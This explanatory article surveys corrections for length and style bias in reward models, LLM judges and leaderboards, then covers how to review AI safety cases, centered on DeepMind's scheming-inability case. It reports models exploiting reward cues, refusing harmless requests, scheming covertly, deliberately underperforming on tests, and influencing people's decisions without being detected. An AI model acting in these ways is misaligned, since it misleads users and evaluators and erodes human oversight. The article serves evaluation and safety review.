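Four models were trained at each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8). At λ = 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer is stated more confidently than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
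| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty did not cause the same damage, which is good evidence that the penalty was responsible.

The experiment is less conclusive about how the penalty did so. Trivia accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, and some of the lost accuracy may have come from cutting useful words rather than from overconfidence. The test was also harsh, because Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model already undervalued long correct answers to math problems. A milder penalty, or a reward model that actually favored length, might have given a better result.

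#### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by their effects on the language model after RLHF, namely whether its true quality improves and whether any other cue irrelevant to quality changes.

| True quality | Other cues stay the same | Another cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
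| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof keeps the answers, the reward model and the correction the same, and shows that changing only the language model that RLHF starts from can produce success, success with a side effect, harmful substitution or overcorrection. For example, a language model can raise its reward by hedging less only if it hedges to begin with. A fixed set of answers written by other models doesn't show how often the model the developer is about to train hedges.

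Scores on RM-Bench and RewardBench, including those reported for Patterning and CIRM, have this limitation. Measuring the language model's own answers after training removes it, provided the evaluator measures true quality and every cue that matters.

#### Published corrections under a harder test

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models. They used best-of-*N* selection, in which a language model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

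One correction subtracts the part of each score that length predicts. Across pooled answers to a set of chat prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-*N* selection compares only answers to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the four newer reward models tended to give shorter answers higher scores after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. With one reward model, the accuracy of the selected answers to math problems fell by 3.6 points.

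The other method, from Fein and colleagues, did better. It still improved the quality of the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, including the two that Lamparth's team had retested. Another 12 reported better quality after optimization but did not track enough other cues, and the remaining 13 did not measure quality after optimization. Most of the corrections may still work, but the published evidence is not enough to show that they do.

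#### What this means for correcting a single cue

Correcting for length alone is risky because length correlates with many other features of a response. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users considered the poster at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, so penalizing length might also encourage agreement with the user. But their own experiment found no significant increase in such agreement.

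Correcting several cues at once only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to their training data, mostly in preferred answers, and then tested reward models on pairs in which the worse answer began with it. Accuracy was 82.6% with ordinary training and 88.6% when DIR corrected only for the phrase. When DIR also corrected for length, accuracy was 84.4%, so most of the gain disappeared. Training can still exploit a cue that nobody measured, however many others the developer corrects.

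### Checking a correction

A developer can detect substitution by training with the original and corrected reward models and comparing the results. Best-of-*N* selection is a first test that takes less compute, but a short RLHF run is closer to real use. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models from different families.

The comparison needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model, such as questions with known answers. Some of the questions should be open-ended, since the damage in the length-penalty experiment didn't show up on the multiple-choice test. The developer should also track cues that the correction did not target, including at least length, stated confidence and agreement with the user. For a model that must handle harmful requests, it would make sense to add apologies, disclaimers and false refusals, which none of the experiments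 described here tracked.

A correction can also change the spread of the scores, which changes the effect of RLHF. When Fein and colleagues corrected one of the Skywork models for hedging, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by only 0.1 points, but the average gap between good and bad answers shrank from 20.2 to 5.2. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, RLHF would favor good answers about a quarter as strongly. A developer who didn't notice this might credit the correction for changes that weaker training would have caused anyway. Rescaling the corrected scores to their original spread makes the comparison fairer.

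#### Testing whether needed length still counts

Some answers need to be long, so the correlation between length and reward shouldn't be zero. In one reward model that Fein and colleagues tested, this correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after a correction that made the model better at recognizing long correct answers.

A better test is whether useful additions raise the score and useless ones don't. Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach. The developer could write three replies:

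- the instructions alone
- the instructions with a warning that mixing bleach with ammonia or acidic cleaners releases toxic gas
- the instructions with a passage of the same length about the history of bleach

The reply with the warning should score highest, and the history should not raise the score. The developer can repeat this comparison with a few hundred questions, before and after the correction. If the reply with the warning scores highest less often afterward, the correction has removed credit for length the answer needs. If the history and the warning both raise the score, the reward model is still rewarding length itself.

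The set should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, each paired with a full answer and a short refusal. Patterning's main target failed on such pairs even though the overall RM-Bench score hardly changed.

### Choosing a method

If a developer can identify mislabeled pairs, the obvious first step is to remove or relabel them. Patterning is more suitable when a benchmark reveals a bias but nobody knows which training pairs cause it. Because it takes 2,000 GPU-hours, it makes the most sense for a developer who will reuse the weights on several models from one family.

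DIR suits someone training a new reward model who can easily label the cue in every pair, such as length or bold text. It takes far fewer resources than Patterning and has some of the better evidence from RLHF, although Li and colleagues did not measure whether it made the trained models more confident.

To reduce length or hedging bias in a finished reward model, the best place to start is Fein and colleagues' method. It needs only a few hundred examples and has worked in best-of-*N* selection, but it is a poor choice for reducing excessive agreement. CIRM covers more style cues, but it changes the reward model's own judgments so little that developers should confirm it has an effect before relying on it. Developers who can't access a reward model's activations can only adjust its scores. A length penalty can work in that case, but it should be small, and developers should check its effect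 among answers to the same prompt.

No one appears to have used these methods to stop a reward model from favoring false refusals. A developer could try Fein and colleagues' approach by comparing activations for harmful replies with and without a false refusal at the start. The resulting direction might also represent genuine refusals, and removing it would then make the reward model worse at recognizing them. Any such test should therefore check that plain refusals of harmful requests still score above the harmful replies.

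## Correcting judges' scores and model rankings for style

People who rank models can estimate how much length and formatting influenced the judges' verdicts, then subtract that influence from the scores. This doesn't require changing the judge, so it works even when the judges are members of the public. But the adjustment can also remove credit that a model earned, and a corrected ranking of preferred answers still measures preference rather than safety. The evidence mostly concerns answer quality or preference.

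### Better scores from judges, little gain in safety

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked whether the models that LLM judges prefer also do better on tests with known answers. They took the judges' scores mainly from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an older GPT-4. For comparison, they combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has about 152,000 test items and gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety.

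The table shows three versions of Llama 3 8B, named after the data used in their first stage of training. The scores are from before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model.

| Version | Judge's score | Safety | World knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 |
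| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 |

The judge's score more than doubled for two of the three models, but only one became noticeably safer and all three lost knowledge. Magpie got by far the highest score from the judge but was less safe than Tulu. Among eight leading models, LiveBench and HELM, two benchmarks with known answers, had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Their correlations with Arena-Hard-Auto were only 0.51 for LiveBench and 0.40 for HELM.

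Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate each answer's style, correctness, safety, completeness and conciseness. Models' style ratings correlated almost perfectly with their overall scores (0.999), compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. These correlations don't prove that the judges gave more weight to style than to safety. Most models had nearly identical safety ratings, so safety could explain little of the difference between their overall scores. The style ratings and overall scores also came from the same judge, so a halo effect could have inflated the correlation between them.

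A better test altered the answers of the highest-scoring model. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error only part of it, but 13% is still a small penalty for getting an important fact wrong. None of the edits made an answer unsafe, so the experiment shows leniency about errors but doesn't test leniency about harm.

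### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In AlpacaEval, another benchmark with an LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with a baseline model's answers. The baseline is also GPT-4 Turbo, so its own win rate is 50% by definition. The baseline's win rate rose to 64.3% when researchers told it to give as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

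Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for this with a regression:

log-odds of winning = difference in model strength + coefficient × length difference + effect of the request

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Before entering the length difference, the researchers rescale it and apply a function that makes each additional word count for less. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate if both models' answers were equally long. When the baseline was told to be concise or detailed, its corrected win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

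After the correction, GPT-4's June 2023 version rose 20 places on the leaderboard, and its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A fine-tuned Mistral model whose answers were more than twice as long fell eight places.

Across 38 models, correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). This correlation doesn't measure safety, and it can't show how much length bias remains, because Chatbot Arena's voters may favor long answers too.

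### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and asks them to vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that most developers use to train reward models. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the formula: the length of the answers and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The length feature is

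(tokens in A − tokens in B) ÷ (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length had the largest effect of the four. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* suggests that the original ranking arose because GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks and Claude refused too many requests. Refusals tend to be short, so the length adjustment may also have reduced the penalty for refusing.

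LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of style control that also adjusts for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard with style control.

Arena was still updating its style-controlled text scores in 2026. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard has shown scores without style control by default since August 2025, because style affects votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, Arena began correcting for two more biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using.

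In October 2026, Arena launched a separate Alignment Index, which uses records of AI agents at work to measure failures such as unauthorized actions. The index is closer to a safety measure than a style-adjusted preference vote is.

### A worked example

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes. The log-odds are ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.405. A's answers are 650 tokens long and B's are 350, so the length difference is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3. If the length coefficient is 1.0, the adjusted log-odds are

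0.405 − 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.105

which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. A real regression applies the adjustment to each vote, but the principle is the same.

The result depends heavily on the coefficient. A's adjusted win rate would be 56% with a coefficient of 0.5, but 49% with a coefficient of 1.5, which would put B ahead.

If A's answers are always longer by the same amount, the votes on A and B don't determine the coefficient. A coefficient of zero with a real lead of 0.405 would fit the votes perfectly, and so would a coefficient of 1.35 with no lead. Arena therefore estimates one coefficient from votes on many pairs of models. The length differences also need to vary between prompts, because the regression can't easily separate a model's strength from a constant length. AlpacaEval gets this variation from its 805 requests and fits a separate coefficient for each model.

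### When the adjustment removes earned credit

The main objection to these corrections is that extra length can be useful. Suppose A's answers are longer because they include safety warnings that users need, and voters chose A because of those warnings. Then A deserved its 60%, and the adjusted 53% is too low.

Whether this happens depends on why longer answers win in the votes used to estimate the coefficient. If voters like length for its own sake, and enough votes compare answers that differ only in padding, the coefficient measures the effect of padding on votes. The regression then subtracts 0.3 for A's length and counts the remaining 0.105, including any credit for the warnings, as part of A's strength.

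But suppose voters don't care about length, and longer answers win more often only because they contain more useful information. The regression might still produce the same coefficient of 1.0. It would then subtract 0.3 from a lead that came entirely from A's better answers. The votes and lengths could be identical in both cases. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer both longer and better.

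To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people label which answers contain a needed warning, then add that label to the regression as a variable. This works only if some long answers lack the warning and some short ones have it. Alternatively, researchers could add padding to randomly chosen answers and measure how the votes change. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang planned to run randomized trials.

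Over-correction is a particular risk when models answer harmful requests, because the right reply is often a short refusal and the wrong one a long set of instructions. If a judge correctly prefers the refusals, the regression will show that shorter replies win, and adjusting for length would then lower the score of the model that refuses. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang mention words associated with refusal as another possible style feature, but refusing a harmful request is part of the reply's substance.

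The adjustment can also overrate a model. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The regression attributed the short answers' losses to their length, so the adjusted win rate was 25.9%, although the unadjusted rate was only 3.7%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, which was still far too high. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers, was even easier to exploit. A model that refuses many harmless requests might be overrated in the same way, even if nobody intends it, because its refusals are short and usually lose.

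### Improving the judge instead

Developers who control the judge can try to reduce its bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline, with five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. To measure bias, Soumik had each judge compare answers with the same content in plain text and in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. The judges also compared short answers with versions nearly three times as long that added no facts. A score of 1 means the judge always chose the markdown or longer answer, 0 means it had no preference, and −1 means it always chose the plain or shorter one.

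| Judge | Markdown | Added length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who compared 30 of the markdown pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, and one of the two people was Soumik. The judges' preference for markdown was strongest for technical and factual answers, and Claude showed no such preference on creative writing, so the judges may have been responding partly to how well lists and headings suit the content.

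The length test used only 50 pairs, so the scores for Claude and GPT-4o could be due to chance. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. They could identify when extra length made an answer more complete, even though some also favored padding.

Soumik then tested whether the strategies made the judges agree more often with human labels. With *reasoning*, the judge is told to analyze the answers step by step before choosing. The *combined* strategy adds a list of criteria and judges each pair in both orders, declaring a tie if the two verdicts differ. The table shows the percentage of agreement on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has ordinary comparisons, and people called about a quarter of them ties. In LLMBar, one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

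| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
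| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |

On MT-Bench, the combined strategy clearly helped Claude and Gemini Flash. Llama's gain was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, and no strategy clearly helped Gemini Pro or GPT-4o. On LLMBar, the combined strategy made three judges worse, partly because it often led to a tie when one answer was clearly better. LLMBar is probably the better guide for safety judgments, since a harmful reply shouldn't tie with a harmless one. Reasoning alone didn't lower any judge's agreement on either benchmark.

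Higher agreement did not always mean less bias. The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points but also slightly raised its preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning lowered Claude's markdown preference to 0.49 but moved GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to 0.26.

### Separating style from content

One way to keep style from swaying a judge is to show the judge only the content. A program can easily remove headings and bold text without changing any words, and Soumik recommends standardizing the format before judging. Extracting the content of a whole reply is riskier because a language model usually has to rewrite the reply, which can change the substance.

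*Style Wins, Substance Loses* tests a safer alternative that extracts the style. A small model reads the text and writes a note for the judge, who still sees the original text. The note names the style, estimates how far it departs from neutral writing, and advises the judge how to avoid being influenced by it. The researchers trained this extractor by adjusting its notes until a judge using them gave verdicts similar to those of a judge with ideal notes.

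They tested the method on 600 scientific ideas, each in 15 versions that varied in style, substance or both. The table shows averages for four general-purpose judges.

| Method | Average score change from style | Stronger idea scored higher | Strong plain idea beat weak persuasive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 0.57 | 50% | 55% |
| Telling the judge to consider style | 0.58 | 55% | 57% |
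| Notes from a general language model | 1.00 | 56% | 85% |
| Notes from the trained extractor | 0.50 | 76% | 90% |

Equal scores count as failures in the last two columns, so 50% isn't the same as guessing. The extractor mainly helped judges recognize stronger ideas more often, but style still affected their scores almost as much as before.

The notes from a general language model seem to have made judges overcorrect. With these notes, the judge Qwen3.5-4B always preferred a strong idea written plainly to a weak one written persuasively. But it picked the stronger idea in only about 50% of the other pairs, down from 80% without notes. It may have been penalizing elaborate writing regardless of the content.

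OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, gave every idea nearly the same score when the researchers supplied summaries of other papers from the same field. Style changed its scores by only 0.08 on average, but OpenReviewer never scored a stronger idea above a weaker one.

The extractor has not been shown to work on safety judgments. A version for safety would need training on disclaimers and false refusals, and testing to confirm that judges still credit real refusals.

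### Choosing a correction and reporting it

Regression corrects averages, so it can show that A's lead over B is probably smaller than it looks, but it can't identify which replies the judge got wrong. It suits leaderboards, especially those based on public votes. A company that uses a judge to block harmful replies needs each verdict to be right, so it should improve the judge instead. The content-only grading instruction that worked for GPT-4o-mini is an easy first step, and removing markdown is worthwhile if the format doesn't affect safety. Step-by-step reasoning is also worth testing. An extractor takes more work and makes most sense for someone who will judge many texts of the same kind.

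Anyone who publishes an adjusted score should publish the unadjusted one next to it, along with enough detail for readers to see what the adjustment assumed. For models A and B, a report might include the following:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted win rate for A | 60% |
| Win rate adjusted for length | 53% |
| Length coefficient and plausible range | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.5) |
| Adjusted win rate across that range | 56% to 49% |
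| Replies that included a needed safety warning | A: 90 of 100; B: 60 of 100 |

The report should also give the number of votes and the margin of error for both win rates. If the adjustment changes which model is ahead, or nearly does, someone should read a sample of the comparisons the longer answer won and record whether the extra text was useful. In this example, a reader who saw only the adjusted win rate would think the models were almost equal, although A gives necessary warnings much more often.

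## Reviewing a developer's safety case or safety report

A safety case can be clearly written and still rest on weak evidence, and reviewers may not notice unless they trace the evidence to its source. No well-known experiment has compared how reviewers judge plain and polished versions of the same case, so the size of any effect is unknown. The existing evidence comes from individual cases and the opinions of safety engineers, and it concerns the safety of whole systems rather than single replies.

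### The parts of a safety case

Safety engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail have used safety cases for decades. The main parts of a safety case are *claims*, *evidence*, and the *arguments* that connect them. A claim might be that a train can stop within a certain distance, and the evidence might be brake tests. The argument would explain why the tests represent the track and weather conditions the train will run in.

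Google DeepMind published a case in 2025 about *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. It concerns the company's internal use of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and in simplified form it has this structure:

| | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model could not cause severe harm, even if it had the wrong goals | Both claims below |
| First claim | To cause severe harm, such a model would need top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness | "Threat modelling and examples", expert consensus |
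| Second claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities | Five tests of stealth, 11 of situational awareness |

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, and its ability to act on that knowledge.

The conclusion depends on both claims being true. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each and the doubts are independent, the argument justifies only 81% confidence in the conclusion. With ten steps, each 95% likely to hold, the figure is 60%. A case can therefore seem convincing at every step and still leave a lot of doubt about the conclusion.

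Many developers publish safety reports that make similar arguments in ordinary prose. A reviewer can analyze them the same way, but first has to work out what the claims are.

A safety case is usually written by the company that wants to use or sell the system. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that conflicting incentives and confirmation bias can both weaken such a case. Even an honest person who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so, and may stop looking for reasons to doubt it.

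### Length, diagrams and the loss of a Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refueling, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case, which was supposed to identify risks of this kind.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but presented the work to its customer as complete.

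The customer and its independent adviser could have found the unfinished work by reading the list of hazards, so a lack of checking explains the failure at least as well as the idea that good writing misled them. But an official-looking document probably made it easier to believe that someone had checked.

Haddon-Cave also criticized military safety cases in general for being long, repetitive and hard to understand, and suggested that some were long partly for the "thud factor". Reviewers are more likely to rely on presentation when a document is long, because someone without time to check hundreds of pages can still see whether the headings, charts and tone seem professional. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter, clearer documents.

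Diagrams of an argument can cause a similar problem. Haddon-Cave cites Tim Kelly, a safety engineer who helped develop one of the main notations for such diagrams. Kelly warned of an "illusion of pictures" in which elaborate, colorful diagrams make both authors and readers overconfident.

AI safety reports can be long too. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz welcomes the report and finds almost all of it meaningfully new, so length is not always padding. But at three minutes a page, reading the report would take more than nine hours, without checking any sources.

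Presentation may sway even experienced reviewers. Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in safety cases, asks "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?" in the slides for a 2025 talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*. His question shows that an expert noticed a conflict between his preference and his judgment, but the slides don't describe the two reports or answer the question, so we can't tell whether presentation caused the conflict.

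### Tracing the evidence in DeepMind's case

The review by Barrett and colleagues, published in April 2026, is a detailed example of careful checking. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

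The reviewers thought DeepMind had presented its argument clearly and designed thoughtful tests. They found the case unusually open about its structure and some of its weaknesses, but still concluded that it had important gaps.

One gap concerned human oversight. DeepMind claims that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infers that a model under similar oversight would need top human-level stealth to do so. A diagram labels the evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or data to support it. The closest thing they found was a short paragraph, which they call an "intuitive analogy", asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company.

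DeepMind's paper describes how a model could cause harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, but this description is not evidence that oversight would prevent such harm.

The reviewers traced or examined other parts of the case in the same way:

| What DeepMind presented | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Expert consensus that severe harm requires basic situational awareness | The two works cited for this suggest that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but don't establish how much. One also discusses harmful failures that require none. |
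| 11 tests of situational awareness | Nine test whether the model realizes that it must change a configuration file to finish a task. |
| Five tests of stealth | Two give meaningful support, and two give weak evidence against the claim. |
| A diagram concluding that the model "could not" cause severe harm | The abstract has the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable", and the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. |

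The number of tests can make evidence seem stronger to a reader than it is. Nine of the eleven tests were near-copies, which may all fail to detect the same ability for the same reason. The reviewers estimated that there were about three distinct tests. They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model lacked the behaviors tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

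#### How strong are the reviewers' counterexamples?

Barrett and colleagues also looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

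Both were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can miss a harmful change, but not that a saboteur could easily make one. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

Société Générale, a case they mention only briefly, is a closer match. In 2008, the French bank lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders concealed huge bets. The trader acted deliberately, and the loss was well above the threshold. DeepMind could reply that he was unusually good at hiding, which would be consistent with its claim about top human-level stealth. The example still shows that the claim needs evidence.

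#### Limits of the review

The reviewers judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to approve a system, although they could not tell whether it had or whether the case was meant as research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a reasonable way to counter the developer's bias but can introduce the opposite bias. Bloomfield helped develop the review method, Assurance 2.0, so the team's favorable opinion of the method is not independent.

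The review also doesn't show how often a well-presented case misleads people. These reviewers had studied how to evaluate safety cases and were looking for faults. Many of the main problems were apparent to them on first reading, especially to those with more experience of AI and safety engineering. A busy official without that experience might have missed them.

### Why explicit structure helps

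The best defense of safety cases is that a clear structure makes errors easier to find. DeepMind's claim about oversight depended on one short paragraph, which a reader of an ordinary report might have missed. The diagram showed the claim separately and labeled its evidence, so the reviewers knew what to look for.

A structured case also gives the developer a place to record doubts. Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters in their analysis of the argument's logic. DeepMind had already noted ten of them, including the possibility that a model acts too quickly for people to stop it, but had missed the lack of evidence for its claim about oversight.

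Kelly's warning about diagrams is compatible with this defense, because a diagram helps reviewers who follow each branch to the evidence but may only impress those who don't. Developers can reduce this risk by linking each evidence label to a specific page or result and explaining why that result supports the claim. Barrett and colleagues criticize DeepMind's case for attaching evidence to claims without such explanations.

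Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod's loss proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", to focus their authors on finding danger instead of demonstrating safety.

### Steps for a review

The steps below are adapted from ones Barrett and colleagues used or recommended. How much work a review needs depends on how much harm the system could do.

1. Choose reviewers with different kinds of expertise, and teach them how safety cases work.
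2. Have each reviewer read the case alone and write down doubts before discussing it.
3. Establish what decision the case supports, what counts as harm, and when the case expires.
4. Describe the whole system, including its tools, memory, monitors and human supervisors.
5. Work out how the system could cause harm, then compare the results with the developer's analysis.
6. Look for defeaters at every step of the argument. Two reviewers can take different branches and then criticize each other's work.
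7. Trace the evidence for important claims to its source, and ask whether it would be less likely if the claim were false.
8. Search for counterexamples.
9. Write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the developer has not justified its conclusion.
10. Return to the first list of doubts and check whether the review has dealt with them.

Reviewers who form their own view first are less likely to adopt the developer's assumptions. They could list possible harms before opening the document, because after reading a well-organized list of risks they may find it hard to notice what is missing. They should also record their judgment before seeing anyone else's verdict, since that could influence them too.

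The first list of doubts was useful again at the end of the DeepMind review, when the team found in it several points that the structured analysis had not developed. For example, the safety case addressed whether the model was able to scheme but not how likely it was to try.

#### Writing a counter-case

A counter-case only has to show that the safety case's conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, not that the system is dangerous. Barrett and colleagues wrote three. In the first, they argue that DeepMind's tests can't establish that the model lacks dangerous abilities, partly because a model might deliberately perform badly. In the second, they challenge the reliance on human oversight. In the third, they argue that test results are not enough without evidence that the company controls changes to the model and has a sound safety culture.

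The second counter-case has roughly this structure:

- DeepMind's conclusion depends on overseeing models at least as effectively as employees.
- DeepMind doesn't specify who would review a model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or what the model could access.
- Models can act faster than people and produce more work than people can check.
- In DeepMind's own tests, models influenced people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.
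- DeepMind has therefore not shown that oversight would be effective enough.

Developers can answer a counter-case like this point by point. A general complaint that the oversight section is unconvincing would be much harder to answer, and might be a reaction to how the section is written.

#### Saving time

Two members of the DeepMind review team systematically rated how strongly each piece of evidence supported its claim. They found that the exercise made them think carefully, but its results were not directly useful, so the team recommends it only if time permits.

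Close contact with the developer could save more time. Barrett and colleagues had to write their own definition of severe harm and build their own model of the system because DeepMind had not supplied either. With closer contact, they could have returned the case early and asked for the missing information.

#### Separating the argument from its presentation

Reviewers can also copy the main claims into a plain table before judging them. For each claim, the table lists the evidence cited, what the source shows, and what would make the claim false. Someone who has not seen the original document can then judge the table. If that person is much less convinced than readers of the original, the reviewers should find out whether the table omitted something important or the original persuaded its readers through presentation rather than evidence.

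This method appears untested for safety cases. A person or model that shortens a claim may remove an important qualification, so a second reviewer should compare the table with the original.

#### Estimating what reviewers missed

If two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their lists of problems gives a rough idea of how many problems they both missed:

estimated total = (problems A found × problems B found) ÷ problems both found

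Suppose reviewer A finds 20 problems, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain unfound. Biologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

The formula assumes that the reviewers' chances of finding a problem are independent. If both are less critical of polished sections, they will miss the same problems there and the estimate will be too low. Bloomfield tried the method on defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini had found in a project report. From a list of 40, the method gave an estimated total of about 70, but Bloomfield calls the calculation speculative, partly because models with similar training may overlook the same things.

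### When a report sounds more certain than its evidence

A dispute about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on a summary sentence. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the report's public version acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's own research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

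METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Unlike Anthropic, however, METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

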